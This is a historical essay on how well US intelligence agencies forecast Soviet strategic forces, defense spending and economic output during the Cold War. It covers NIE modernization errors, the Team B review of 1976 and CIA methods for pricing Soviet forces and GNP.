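By the mid-1970s, the main difficulty for analysts had shifted from forecasting the number of Soviet missiles to forecasting modernization, or how fast the Soviets would replace old missiles and bombers with new ones. CIA analysts reviewed these forecasts in an April 1989 evaluation, *Intelligence Forecasts of Soviet Intercontinental Attack Forces*. In 1975 the agencies had predicted that the Soviets would replace over 90% of their delivery vehicles by 1985, but the Soviets replaced less than 60%.

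Soviet records support this finding. Podvig's table shows that 420 of the 1,397 Soviet ICBMs in 1985 were UR-100Ks, an upgraded version of a 1960s missile. The upgraded version had been in service since 1971. These missiles made up about a sixth of the total force of about 2,500 missiles and bombers, so 90% of the force could not have been replaced. The forecast for heavy bombers was less accurate. The agencies had expected the Soviets to replace 94% of them by 1985, but the only replacements were newer models of an old type, which made up about 15% of the bomber force.

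The CIA's analysts found that the agencies had substantially overestimated the pace of modernization in every NIE from 1974 through 1986. Each NIE included several force projections, based on high, moderate or low levels of Soviet effort, and even the low-effort projections were too high. In 1985 the agencies projected that the Soviets would replace virtually all their ICBMs within ten years. When the analysts checked, more than a third of the way through that period, only about 10% of the force was new.

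The evaluation found that part of the error came from new weapons entering service later than the agencies had forecast, and part from the Soviets then deploying them more slowly than forecast. Of 17 weapon systems that the agencies had expected to reach initial operational capability since 1970, they forecast the date too early for ten, accurately for six and too late for one. If the forecasts were independent and early and late errors were equally likely, ten or more of the eleven misses would be early about once in 170 tries. The forecasts were not independent, so the real odds are less extreme. The tally also depends on how close a forecast must come to count as accurate. The CIA's reviewers of the 1967 estimates had already wondered whether a forecast that missed by a year was wrong, and if so, how wrong.

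The CIA's analysts gave three reasons why the forecast dates were too early. The agencies had misunderstood what the Soviet military wanted, the Soviets had slowed some programs to stay within arms control limits, and some weapons had run into serious and expensive technical problems. Only the first is plainly a failure to understand the Soviet Union. A careful analyst in 1975 could not have known which weapon would have trouble, but weapons programs commonly do, and a good forecast of the whole force would have allowed for it.

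Analysts based their projected deployment rates on the buildup of the late 1960s, a pace the Soviets never came near again. According to Garthoff's figures, the number of ICBM launchers rose by about 500 between mid-1969 and 1970. Podvig's table shows that the Soviets took about five years, from 1974 to 1979, to deploy nearly 500 ICBMs with multiple warheads. The agencies had underestimated the earlier buildup and then treated its pace as normal. Outside critics also pressed for higher forecasts, among them the Team B panel of 1976, which thought the NIEs too complacent.

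The method of projection could also compound errors. Analysts sometimes expected a weapon's successor to arrive very soon after the original. To make room for it, they projected that the Soviets would deploy the original quickly and scrap it just as quickly. If they set the successor's date too early, they could therefore overestimate the pace of both waves of modernization.

Each program could look reasonable on its own. Suppose the Soviets have ten new weapons in development, and each has a 70% chance of arriving on schedule. An analyst asked about any one of them should say that it will probably be on time. But if the programs are independent, the chance that all ten will be on time is only about 3%, so a projection that assumes they all will be describes a force that the Soviets will almost certainly not have. CIA analysts noticed a similar problem in 1982, when they realized that the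 projected forces would require a huge and unlikely rise in Soviet spending, but they couldn't say which programs Moscow would cut.

### Correct totals with wrong parts

The forecasts of warheads looked much more accurate than the forecasts of modernization. From 1970 to 1977 the actual number always fell between the agencies' high and low projections. This was not a very demanding test, since one of the high projections of 1973 and 1974 was twice the actual number. The 1989 evaluation attributes the accuracy of the early forecasts to sound estimates of how many warheads each ICBM would carry and how fast the Soviets would deploy these missiles. It calls the success of the mid-1970s fortuitous. The agencies had projected far too many new missiles, which roughly offset their projection of only about half as many warheads per submarine missile as the Soviets deployed.

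If analysts forecast 200 new submarine missiles with three warheads each, and the Soviets deploy 100 with six warheads each, the forecast and actual totals are both 600 warheads. A reviewer who checks only the total will call the forecast perfect, even though it predicted twice as many missiles as were deployed and half as many warheads on each.

Correcting one mistake can make the analysts' total much less accurate. Suppose a test flight shows that the missile carries six warheads, and they correct that figure but leave the number of missiles at 200. Their forecast is now 1,200 warheads, double the true number. Something like this may have happened after 1977. Garthoff reports that even the lowest projection of warheads was too high in every year from 1978 through 1985.

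In 1960 the agencies overestimated the future Soviet ICBM force and underestimated the force of shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe and Asia, and the two errors nearly cancelled out. In August they forecast up to 700 ICBMs by mid-1963. In December they expected the Soviets to stop at about 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which brought the combined forecast to up to about 950. By 1964 the Soviets had 209 ICBM launchers and 709 shorter-range launchers, or 918 in all. The combined forecast was within 4% of that total, although each part was off by more than 450.

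Wohlstetter pointed out that the two errors roughly offset each other, and blamed them on American ethnocentrism. Analysts had assumed that the Soviets cared most about reaching the United States, but they had given priority to the American and allied forces close to their borders. A reviewer who scored only the total would have missed the most important misjudgment of the period.

### How soon the bias was visible

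A ten-year forecast also contains figures for the years in between, so a reviewer can start checking it early. An early check of the 1975 forecast would have given only weak evidence of error. At a steady pace toward 90%, the Soviets would have replaced 36% of their ICBMs by 1979. Podvig's figures imply that they replaced roughly 400 of about 1,400, or 29%, and a reviewer could have attributed the shortfall to a slow start. The Soviets then slowed down, partly because they were also replacing the first versions of their multiple-warhead ICBMs with better ones. They had about 490 ICBMs with multiple warheads in 1979 and about 780 in 1985.

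Dates of entry into service gave an earlier warning. In 1972 the agencies expected a new heavy bomber in 1978. They repeatedly pushed the date back, and the bomber appeared in small numbers in 1988. By 1978 at the latest, an analyst could have asked how many other new weapons were late.

Reviewers can also look for bias in the direction of revisions before any outcome is known. When analysts have used their evidence well, new evidence should push a forecast up about as often as down. If they keep revising it the same way, they are probably still too cautious. In 1965 the agencies forecast 500 to 1,000 Soviet ICBMs for the middle of the next decade. They raised the forecast to 800 to 1,200 in 1966 and to 1,000 to 1,500 in 1967, then raised the low end again in 1968. The target dates shifted slightly from year to year, but a reader in 1967 had good reason to expect a further rise. According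 to a Wilson Center study, people inside the government came to see the estimates of Soviet strategic forces as a problem from the mid-1960s, and the ICBM forecasts of 1966 and 1967 differed widely.

According to Garthoff, each year after 1974 the agencies quietly lowered figures that had proved too high, but generally left the new long-range projections as inflated as before. The CIA's analysts spotted this pattern in 1982, when even the 1974 forecast had two years left to run, so they could see that the errors ran consistently in one direction without waiting ten years. With systematic checks, they might have seen it two or three years sooner. It would be unfair to expect them to have seen it much earlier than that, because the figures for the late 1970s were ambiguous and the last famous mistake had been an underestimate.

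The bias persisted after it was recognized. By 1986 the CIA had a method that ran thousands of random simulations for each uncertain quantity, so the forecast allowed for delays without analysts having to predict which program would be delayed. On April 22, 1986, Douglas MacEachin, the head of the CIA's office of Soviet analysis, wrote a memorandum about the projections. He proposed a footnote to that year's NIE to explain the problem, but the agencies approved the estimate two days later without it.

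The CIA's *Soviet Forces and Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Mid-1990s* (1986) forecast in its first key judgment that the Soviets would replace "nearly all" of their deployed intercontinental forces by the mid-1990s. The previous edition, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict*, made the same forecast in almost the same words. The December 1988 estimate still forecast extensive modernization of every part of the force by the late 1990s.

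The main remedy in the 1989 evaluation is for the agencies to compare each year's projection with all the projections of the past ten years and to publish the comparison routinely. Comparing it only with last year's can hide a long trend, because each annual adjustment is small. If analysts say every year that a bomber is six years away, each new estimate moves the date by a single year, which looks like ordinary updating. Comparing a decade of estimates would show that the bomber was still forecast to be six years away.

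Such a comparison shows the direction of an error better than it shows how much to correct. Analysts might have scaled the forecasts down by the ratio of past results to past predictions. The Soviets had replaced under 60% of the force when the agencies expected over 90%, so this rule would have changed "virtually all" in the 1985 estimate to roughly 60%. That would have been a clear improvement but probably still too high, since only about 10% of the ICBMs were new by early 1989. But in 1965, a rule based on the missile gap would have cut forecasts that were already far too low. Past errors help correct new forecasts only while their causes persist, so analysts also need to know why the earlier forecasts were wrong.

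The evaluation also proposed that analysts stop relying on one dominant factor, as they had relied on the SALT limits, and give more weight to Soviet economic trouble. It recommended that the high and low projections describe the results of particular political, economic or military developments. Until then, "low" had meant only that the Soviets would make less effort, so a reader could not tell what would have to happen for the low projection to come true, or how likely that was.

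The agencies had little time to apply any of this to the Soviet Union. In December 1988 they had forecast 80 to 120 new Blackjack heavy bombers by the late 1990s. In August 1991, in the last estimate of the series, they cut this to about 40 by 2000 and said the forecast assumed no "collapse of central authority or the economy".

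## Team B and the revised estimate of Soviet defense spending

From 1964 to 1968, US intelligence agencies repeatedly wrote that they did not expect the Soviet Union to match the American force of missiles and bombers. By 1973 the Soviet force was larger. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, outsiders who advised the White House on intelligence, thought the agencies were still underestimating Soviet progress. In August 1975 the board's chairman, retired admiral George Anderson, asked President Ford to order a competing analysis.

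William Colby, then Director of Central Intelligence, suggested that the board first examine an NIE already under way. The board did so, found weaknesses, and asked again in April 1976. George H. W. Bush, who had by then replaced Colby, agreed. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence traced this history in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) and found that board members also took an active part in choosing the outside panels' members.

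Three panels studied low-altitude air defenses, missile accuracy, and Soviet strategic policy and objectives, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). "Team B" usually means the third panel, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. Its members and advisers included the veteran defense official Paul Nitze, the retired general Daniel Graham, and Paul Wolfowitz, then at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. They wrote in their report, CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), that the organizers had deliberately picked people "known to take a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat".

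Team B worked from the same secret data as the official analysts and heard from several briefers, including Sherman Kent. The members had at most twelve weeks, and they admitted that this hurt the report. The Senate committee thought the choice of members had decided the panel's conclusions in advance. That is a good reason to discount Team B's overall verdict, but some of its arguments were good, and they all still need to be answered.

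### The charge of mirror-imaging

The agencies learned a great deal about Soviet weapons from satellites and listening posts, but very little about what the weapons were for. Analysts can't interpret a new missile without some idea of its purpose. If they never state that idea, Team B argued, they will assume the purpose their own country would have. Pipes and the other members called this "mirror-imaging" and thought it the worst flaw in the NIEs.

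American officials mostly regarded nuclear war as suicide and nuclear weapons as useful only for deterring an attack. According to Team B, the agencies had assumed that Soviet leaders agreed. If so, those leaders would stop building nuclear weapons once they had a secure deterrent, and would then want to spend more on consumers. Team B concluded from Soviet history and military writing that Soviet leaders treated nuclear weapons as one of many means of getting their way, sought superiority, and believed that they could fight and win a nuclear war. As evidence, it cited Soviet civil defense and more than 700 command posts and other sites that the Soviets had strengthened against nuclear attack.

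The first half of this argument has a good deal of support. The agencies' low missile forecasts of the 1960s did rest on such an assumption. Garthoff, who is scathing about Team B, also finds mirror-imaging in the low estimates of the Soviet forces aimed at Europe and Asia.

Mirror-imaging can also make a threat look larger. In the 1950s, analysts who assumed that the Soviets shared the American interest in long-range weapons forecast far too many Soviet heavy bombers and aerial tankers. Team B's history of the NIEs on Soviet strategic forces begins in 1962, so like Wohlstetter's series it leaves out the missile gap and makes underestimation look permanent. Team B's members rightly said that analysts' worst errors of method show up only when someone tracks the estimates on a subject over many years, but they did not go back far enough.

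Team B did some mirror-imaging of its own. The agencies disagreed over whether the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber, was meant for targets in the United States or for targets nearer home. Team B pointed out that the US Air Force counted its own FB-111 as a strategic bomber, although it had a shorter range than the Backfire and would need refueling on the way to the Soviet Union, and argued that the Soviets could use the Backfire in the same way. Team B acknowledged that the Soviets had few tankers, had practiced refueling very little and had not based the planes for such missions. But it gave more weight to the Backfire's capabilities and to how the Americans used a similar plane than to how the Soviets were using theirs.

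Team B's interpretation of Soviet statements was also a problem. It argued that a dictatorship's internal pronouncements work as orders, so its leaders must broadly mean them, whereas reassuring words to foreigners were probably meant to mislead. It attributed Soviet caution in past crises to military weakness and expected that caution to fade as the Soviet military grew stronger. Each claim is plausible, but together they leave little that a Soviet leader could have said or done in 1976 to count against the theory.

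### Team B's own forecasts

Team B judged the agencies by their track record. Its own report can now be judged the same way, because it contains several claims about Soviet weapons that can be checked against later events. The outcomes below come from Garthoff, who had helped to negotiate the SALT agreements and was not neutral.

| Subject | Team B's view in 1976 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bomber | Perhaps 500 built by early 1984 | 235 |
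| SS-16, a mobile ICBM | The program would "continue apace" and gain multiple warheads | The Soviets deployed none |
| SS-20, a mobile missile of shorter range | Substantial numbers, which the Soviets could quickly convert into ICBMs | Large numbers, none converted |
| Missile defense | A mobile system | The Soviets did not field one |
| Hunting American missile submarines | A real chance of success within ten years | The threat did not arise |
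| Military effort | An intense buildup that the civilian economy would not restrain | Growth in spending had just slowed |

Team B's Backfire forecast was more than twice the true number. The team hedged it with "perhaps", but also wrote that a recent factory expansion might mean even higher production. It also argued that so many Backfires, together with a smaller new bomber, would be more than the Soviets needed for targets near their borders, so some must be for the United States. That argument is much weaker with fewer than half as many Backfires. The Soviets eventually trained and deployed the Backfire for missions around their own borders, as the CIA had predicted.

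Team B was right that the Soviets would deploy the SS-20 on a large scale, as they did in the late 1970s and early 1980s. This was only a slight improvement on the agencies' forecasts, since most of their analysts already expected the SS-20 to replace the older missiles aimed at Europe and Asia. Team B added a warning that the Soviets could suddenly convert SS-20s to ICBMs, which they never did.

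Team B's members complained that the NIEs of 1973 to 1975 had underestimated Soviet progress in missile accuracy. Garthoff finds that Team B overestimated the accuracy of the two main new ICBMs. Podvig uses Soviet records to show that the agencies Team B criticized were already overstating Soviet accuracy by 1974.

The panel's weakest reasoning was about submarines. In 1975 the agencies had written that the Soviets had little potential over the next ten years to find and track American missile submarines in the open ocean. Team B noted that the Soviets had spent heavily on the problem and that American analysts understood some of the methods poorly, which were reasonable grounds for less certainty. But the panel then wrote that "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand", and that the Soviets might already have deployed one. It took the lack of any sign of a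 system as a hint that one was hidden. It declined to give a probability and said only that the chance of success was "not zero", a claim that no outcome could have proved wrong.

No event has tested the claims about civil defense. Team B thought the Soviets wanted to keep casualties in a nuclear war below 10 million and saw no reason they would fail if they continued their efforts. By early 1980 CIA studies put immediate Soviet casualties at about 40 million, including 15 million dead, even if the Soviets had time to evacuate their cities and fill their shelters. With little or no preparation, casualties would be about 120 million, including 85 million dead.

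Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the NIE proved wrong. That goes a little too far, given his own comments on mirror-imaging, and the Senate committee thought the panel had made some useful technical points. He is mostly right about the weapons forecasts. Those in the NIEs of the same years were usually too high, and where Team B differed from them, it nearly always predicted a greater threat.

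### The reply that Team B was about intentions

Team B's defenders can answer that its subject was Soviet intentions, so counting bombers is the wrong test. The members said in their introduction that they were describing what the Russians were striving for, "without trying to assess their chances of success". A government can want 500 bombers and fail to build them. Ten years later, in Commentary's *Team B The Reality Behind the Myth* (1986), Pipes presented the episode as part of a change in American strategic thinking, away from the doctrine that each side is safe as long as it can destroy the other. A senior official circulated the article to all the national intelligence officers as worth reading. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprinted text from Team B's report.

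The reply has some merit, but Team B had inferred Soviet intentions largely from the weapons. It wrote that the "scope and vigor" of the Soviet programs left little reasonable doubt that Moscow wanted the greatest superiority it could get. If the programs were smaller and slower than Team B believed, there was more room for doubt. The remaining evidence came from Soviet doctrine, and Team B had to explain away part of it. It wrote that Soviet leaders had never embraced the American idea of mutual deterrence, but conceded a few lines later that Khrushchev had appeared to accept it in the early 1960s, which it attributed to Soviet weakness at the time.

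Evidence that has emerged since 1991 suggests that Team B was partly right about how the Soviets planned to fight. Garthoff writes that from the 1950s, the Soviet strategy in case of war was an all-out offensive into Western Europe, either in response to a Western attack or just before one. But such a plan is compatible with a strong wish to avoid war. Soviet war planners, like those in NATO, always assumed that the other side would start it.

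Team B's larger claim was that Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war and expected this to let them bully the West. Garthoff has found no evidence that they ever believed this, though he admits that the question can't be fully resolved. According to Podvig's records, Soviet planners assumed that their missiles were far less accurate than U.S. officials feared, so anyone in Moscow who knew the planners' figures had little reason to expect a successful first strike in the early 1980s.

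Team B had warned that the threat might peak between 1980 and 1983. In 1981 Soviet intelligence began an unprecedented alert against a surprise nuclear attack by the United States and NATO, and the alarm was greatest in late 1983. That alarm is hard to reconcile with the idea that Soviet leaders thought the balance had moved decisively in their favor. They may still have wanted superiority, as frightened governments often do. Team B's defenders can also cite the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

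The prediction that a stronger Soviet Union would behave more aggressively was never properly tested, because the Soviets never reached the superiority that Team B described. They passed the United States in the number of missiles and bombers, but in 1980 they had about 6,000 strategic warheads to the Americans' 9,200, and they never caught up.

### What the exercise did to the estimates

The substance of Team B's report quickly reached the press. In December 1976 a newspaper article said that the challenge had turned that year's NIE "around 180 degrees", a claim the Senate committee later called incorrect. Garthoff thinks Team B had little direct effect. Some of the CIA's statements on Soviet objectives became more guarded, and the military intelligence services, whose dissents already resembled Team B's views, felt encouraged. He says new evidence explains why some force estimates moved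 toward Team B's. The higher estimates of missile accuracy, for example, followed Soviet test flights in late 1977 and early 1978.

The committee examined procedure and declined to judge whose estimates were right. It considered the idea of an outside review legitimate and found that the two panels on technical subjects had worked well, with real exchange between the sides. It found little such exchange on Soviet objectives, where the intelligence agencies had made things worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents. Senator Gary Hart went further in a separate statement, calling the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the NIE bleaker.

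The committee wanted outside reviews to continue, with panelists from across the range of expert opinion. A balanced panel might well have questioned the assumption about deterrence without doubling the number of Backfire bombers. But the evidence would still have been thin, and everyone involved would still have known which policy each answer would help.

### How the CIA priced the Soviet forces

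Team B found further support in a dispute over Soviet defense spending. Until 1975 the CIA had estimated that defense took 6 to 8% of Soviet gross national product (GNP), the total value of what a country produces in a year. That was about the same as the American share. Team B complained that the figure had lulled senior readers into thinking the military balance could never become very uneven.

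The Soviet government published a defense budget, but Western analysts did not trust it. In 1968 it showed a rise of about 15%, but Western experts thought the real increase was about half that, according to NATO (1968). American analysts therefore built their own total from what they could see. They counted what the Soviet armed forces had or did in a year, including the soldiers on duty, the tanks and missiles delivered, the bases under construction and the maintenance. Then they put a price on each item and added up the results. NATO's specialists called this the "building block approach".

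CIA analysts estimated Soviet defense spending in both dollars and rubles. The dollar estimate was what it would cost to reproduce the Soviet forces in the United States, at American prices and wages. It gave Washington a rough comparison with its own defense effort. The ruble estimate was what the forces cost the Soviet Union. Soviet weapons prices were secret, so the analysts used the few they had and relied on ratios between ruble and dollar prices for other goods. To work out these ratios, the CIA sometimes bought Soviet products and had American manufacturers appraise them. The analysts then divided the ruble total by their estimate of Soviet GNP to get the share of output that went to defense, which they called the burden.

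An error at any of these steps has its own consequences. If the count is wrong, the analysts have misjudged the forces. If the count is right but the ruble prices are wrong, they know what the Soviets have but not what the Soviets gave up to get it. If the GNP estimate is wrong, the estimated burden will be wrong even when the defense figures are correct.

### The revision of May 1976

In May 1976 the CIA announced that its ruble prices had been much too low. The main figures come from Noren, one of the CIA economists who worked on the subject, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*. They include what the Soviets might themselves count as defense.

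| | Estimate a year earlier | Estimate of May 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 1970 | 29 billion rubles | 40–50 billion |
| Spending in 1975 | 34 billion rubles | 55–60 billion |
| Growth per year, 1970–75 | 3% | 4–5% |
| Share of GNP | Less than 8% | 11–13% |

By these figures, the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet defense spending in 1975 by 62 to 76%, and its estimate of the defense burden from under 8% to about 12%. Both increases are smaller than the doubling people often describe. That description fits Team B's account better. Team B wrote that a person who had examined the Soviet military budget for 1970 had reported a total twice the American estimate. The CIA's new figure for that year was a little lower than that.

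About 90% of the increase came from what analysts had learned about Soviet prices and costs, and hardly any from finding additional weapons. Suppose analysts have counted 100 new tanks in a country whose output is worth 100 million rubles. They think each tank costs 80,000 rubles, so the tanks take 8 million rubles, or 8% of output. They then learn from accounts supplied by a defector from the factory that each tank actually costs 120,000 rubles. The tanks now take 12% of output, though their number and quality haven't changed. The analysts have discovered that the factory is less efficient than they had thought, because it uses 50% more labor and steel to make each tank.

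If they had discovered 50 more tanks at the old price, the total would also have gone up to 12 million rubles, but the army would have been 50 percent larger. A newspaper reader who saw only the two totals couldn't tell these cases apart. The dollar estimate can help distinguish them because it depends on the count and on American prices. It stays the same in the first case and rises by 50 percent in the second. In 1976 the CIA's dollar estimate of Soviet defense hardly changed, and the agency said its view of the size and strength of the Soviet forces had not changed either.

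Team B took the revised estimate as proof of how determined the Soviets were, since they were evidently willing to pay far more for their forces than previously estimated. That is a fair inference about their priorities up to 1975. But a heavier burden is also harder to keep increasing, especially when the economy is slowing. Team B considered only the first implication and wrote that the civilian economy was unlikely to constrain Soviet strategic forces in the foreseeable future.

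There had been reasons to doubt the old figure. The CIA paper *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* discusses the so-called GNP paradox. Soviet GNP was about half of American GNP and the Soviet military effort was at least as large, yet defense appeared to take about the same share of both. If relative prices had been the same in both countries, the Soviet share would probably have been about twice the American one. Relative prices did differ, so the old figure was possible, but the puzzle should have made people examine the ruble prices closely, and some did. In a 1975 Department of Defense memorandum, an official argued that the true share was much more likely to be 10 to 20% than 6 to 8%. The CIA's new range falls near the bottom of that 10 to 20% range.

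### The slowdown that analysts missed

The CIA corrected its estimate of the level of Soviet defense spending shortly before it misjudged the trend. *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, which covered 1967 to 1977, reported that spending had grown by 4 to 5% a year. In April 1981, after more than 40 research projects, CIA analysts concluded that spending would have to keep rising through the 1980s to pay for all the weapons programs under way. As in the force projections, they made too little allowance for programs that would be delayed or cut back.

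In 1982 the analysts re-examined their figures for the years since 1976 and found that total defense spending had grown by only about 2% a year and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown at all. The CIA published the finding in 1983. *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*, a Los Angeles Times article on a 1986 joint report by the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, puts the start of the slowdown earlier, in 1974. If that is right, the slowdown began two years before Team B met and about eight years before the analysts recognized it.

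The Soviets kept buying weapons at a high rate while their spending on them stayed flat. A country that buys 1,000 tanks every year has zero growth in procurement but 10,000 new tanks after ten years. Forecasters had expected the rate of buying to keep rising.

The analysts never agreed on why procurement had leveled off. They suggested technical delays, transport bottlenecks, shortages of energy and raw materials, and perhaps a decision to spend less. A later draft, which the CIA didn't issue, argued that planners had built the slower growth into the five-year plan for 1976 to 1980. In 1985 Robert Gates, then a senior CIA official, suggested that Soviet leaders may have thought the threat from abroad manageable and the existing level of procurement high enough. If shortages caused the slowdown, Team B was wrong to say that the economy would not hold the military back, but if the leaders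 felt they had enough, it was wrong about its more basic claim that they were seeking superiority.

The new figures were inconvenient for the Reagan administration, which was using the growth of Soviet spending to argue for a large American buildup. Noren recalls strong resistance from senior CIA officials and the Department of Defense. According to Garthoff, administration officials responded by no longer mentioning the spending gap.

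### Too low and too high at once

Some critics thought the CIA's figures were too high and others thought they were too low, often without noticing that they were talking about different numbers. Those who thought the estimates too low usually meant the burden, which is defense spending as a share of GNP. Charles Wolf, an economist at RAND, commented on Noren's paper about a decade after the Soviet collapse and put the burden closer to 25% than to the CIA's 11 to 15%. Much of the gap may come from different estimates of the size of the economy. Wolf thought Soviet GNP had been at most 30% of American GNP, while the CIA had said about 50%. If output was only three-fifths of what the CIA believed and defense spending was the same, a burden of 15% becomes 25%.

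Critics who thought the estimates were too high had a good case against the dollar comparisons. CIA's *A Dollar Cost Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities 1966-76* put the Soviet effort in 1976 at about $120 billion, a third more than the United States spent. But pricing Soviet forces in dollars makes them look large, because the Soviet Union had many poorly paid conscripts and the method counts each of them at an American soldier's pay. Pricing both forces in rubles has the opposite bias, because the advanced equipment that the Americans favored was relatively expensive in the Soviet Union. In the latest calculations Noren gives, the cost of Soviet defense between 1973 and 1987 exceeded that of American defense by 21% in dollars but only 7% in rubles.

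The result also depended on which countries were compared. When analysts compared the two alliances for 1976 to 1986, NATO's programs cost 15% more than those of the Warsaw Pact. Administrations of both parties nonetheless relied on the comparison between the two superpowers when they asked Congress for money. William Kaufmann, a consultant to the Department of Defense in the 1970s, said that from about 1973 he had "turned very strongly to the CIA estimates" to show why the American budget should grow.

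In the late 1980s an outside committee under the economist James Millar reviewed the CIA's economic work for the House intelligence committee. It praised most of the work but thought the estimates of defense spending and the defense burden used thin data and questionable methods, and it called the dollar figures misleading. Noren defends the estimates as the only ones built on a detailed count of Soviet forces. He points out that some rival calculations put the growth of Soviet defense spending at more than 10% a year, and he thinks American budgets would have been higher if officials had believed them.

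The end of the Soviet Union settled only part of this dispute. Podvig's records confirm that the CIA had counted Soviet missiles well, so at least one part of its method was sound. Noren thinks the final version of the spending trend, with its slowdown in the mid-1970s, fits what Soviet leaders said about defense after 1985. Both points count against the view that the buildup kept accelerating.

The size of the burden is still disputed. In Noren's series, which uses 1982 prices, it stays between 14 and 16% from 1960 to 1990. In the joint report of 1986, it rises from 12–14% in the early 1970s to 15–17% in the early 1980s. A complete set of Soviet accounts would narrow the range but might not settle the dispute, because Soviet officials set the prices, and a tank factory with first claim on the best steel and engineers did not necessarily pay what they were worth. No one can now fully redo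 the CIA's own calculations either. The agency dropped the dollar estimates in the late 1980s, when Soviet spending was falling and fewer people in Washington wanted them, and the records needed to put the whole series into a single year's prices are no longer available.

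## The size and growth of the Soviet economy

In May 1991 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan asked in the New York Times whether the country still needed the CIA. He wrote that for thirty years the intelligence agencies had "systematically misinformed successive Presidents" about the size and growth of the Soviet economy, which he said had turned out to be about a third as large as they thought. He also claimed to have seen as early as 1979 that Soviet growth was coming to a halt, while the agencies "kept reporting that the economy was soaring". *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (Trachtenberg, 2018) collects these charges and shows that many newspaper columnists repeated them as fact.

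The agencies warned of the Soviet economy's decline, contrary to the claim that they missed it. In August 1977, two years before Moynihan's insight, the New York Times ran a headline about a CIA report to Congress that predicted a Soviet slowdown. Two days before Moynihan's 1991 article, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported a CIA assessment that Soviet output was "declining at an accelerating rate" and that conditions were at least twice as bad as Moscow's statistics indicated. The claim about the economy's size is harder to judge because the answer depends on the method used to add up its output.

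### How the CIA measured Soviet output

The Soviet government published its own measure, net material product, which left out most services and all depreciation. The CIA's 1982 study of Soviet output estimated that these omissions made up about a fourth of the resources the country used to produce goods and services. Official growth rates were also too high. Noren reports that official rates for industry around 1960 exceeded the CIA's estimates by about two percentage points a year.

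The CIA therefore built its own accounts. *Status of GAO's Review of Estimates of the Soviet Economy* (Mendelowitz, 1990), Senate testimony from Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), describes the method. Analysts chose a base year, most recently 1982, and worked out what Soviet households and the state had earned and spent that year. This gave them GNP in official ruble prices, which they broke down by branch of the economy and by use. But official prices poorly reflected production costs, because the state taxed some goods, subsidized others and set profits arbitrarily. The analysts removed the taxes and subsidies and assumed that capital earned the same return everywhere.

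To estimate growth, analysts mostly used physical quantities, such as tons of steel, and weighted each branch of the economy by its share of output in the base year. For example, if industry makes up 60% of output and grows by 5%, while agriculture makes up 40% and shrinks by 1%, total output grows by 2.6%. This calculation doesn't require dollar values or information about the American economy.

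The official exchange rate was no use for comparing the two economies, so the analysts compared the ruble and dollar prices of the same goods. They used a weighted average of these price ratios to convert one country's output into the other's currency, and estimated that Soviet GNP in 1989 was about half of American GNP.

An estimate of the Soviet economy's size can be wrong while the estimate of its growth rate is right, as long as the percentage error in size stays constant. An error in the growth rate, however, accumulates and eventually makes the estimated size wrong too.

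### Steel and cars in two currencies

Suppose each country makes only steel and cars, in the amounts and at the prices below.

| | US output | Soviet output | Price in dollars | Price in rubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 100 units | 80 units | 1 | 1 |
| Cars | 100 units | 20 units | 1 | 5 |

The Soviet economy is 50% as large as the American one when output is valued in dollars (100 against 200), but only 30% as large when it is valued in rubles (180 against 600). Both figures are correct, and they differ because cars are scarce and expensive in the Soviet Union, so ruble prices give the most weight to the product in which the Soviets are furthest behind. According to Noren, the dollar figure roughly measures how well each country could produce the Soviet mix of goods, and the ruble figure how well each could produce the American mix.

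The CIA usually quoted the geometric mean of the two figures (the square root of their product), which is about 39% in this example. The CIA's actual comparison for 1955 was similar, with Soviet GNP at 53.4% of American GNP in dollars and 26.8% in rubles, and a geometric mean of 37.8%.

Overlooking the poor quality of Soviet goods makes all of these figures too high. Suppose analysts match each Soviet car with an American one, but the Soviet car is worth half as much. The 20 Soviet cars are then worth 10 dollars, and the Soviet share in dollars falls from 50% to 45%. In rubles, each American car is worth two Soviet ones, or 10 rubles, so American output is worth 1,100 rubles and the Soviet share falls from 30% to about 16%. The mean drops from 39% to 27%, so overlooking the quality of one product has made the Soviet economy look more than 40% too large.

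Unsold goods have a smaller effect in this example. If 10 of the 80 units of Soviet steel rust in a yard because nobody wants them, leaving them out lowers the mean from 39% to about 36%. But GNP conventionally includes unsold goods. In a market economy, a firm that keeps making unwanted goods will eventually cut its prices or close, whereas a Soviet factory could go on making them for years and record them at full price in its accounts.

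CIA analysts knew about these problems. They made some adjustments for quality, which Noren calls fairly arbitrary, and warned readers that their ratios were an upper bound. Douglas MacEachin, the former head of Soviet analysis, concedes in *The Tyrannical Numbers*, a chapter of a 1996 defense of the agency's record, that the CIA "almost certainly failed to account fully" for differences in quality and that many readers missed the warnings.

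The CIA's *World Factbook* for 1987 gave West Germany a slightly lower output per head than East Germany because two analysts had converted the figures to dollars differently. One had converted East German output by comparing prices, and the other had converted West German output at the market exchange rate of 1985, when the dollar was unusually strong. Another CIA handbook from the same year used one method for both countries and put output per head 32% higher in West Germany than in East Germany. Critics still cite the *Factbook* comparison as evidence of what the CIA believed.

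### Three estimates of growth

The CIA revised its growth figures as its data and methods changed. Trachtenberg (2014) compared three versions in a draft of the later article. They appear here as average annual percentages, with the American growth rates the CIA gave in 1982.

| Period | Estimated in 1967 | Estimated in 1982 | Estimated in 1990 | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–55 | 6.8 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
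| 1956–60 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| 1961–65 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| 1966–70 | | 5.2 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| 1971–75 | | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
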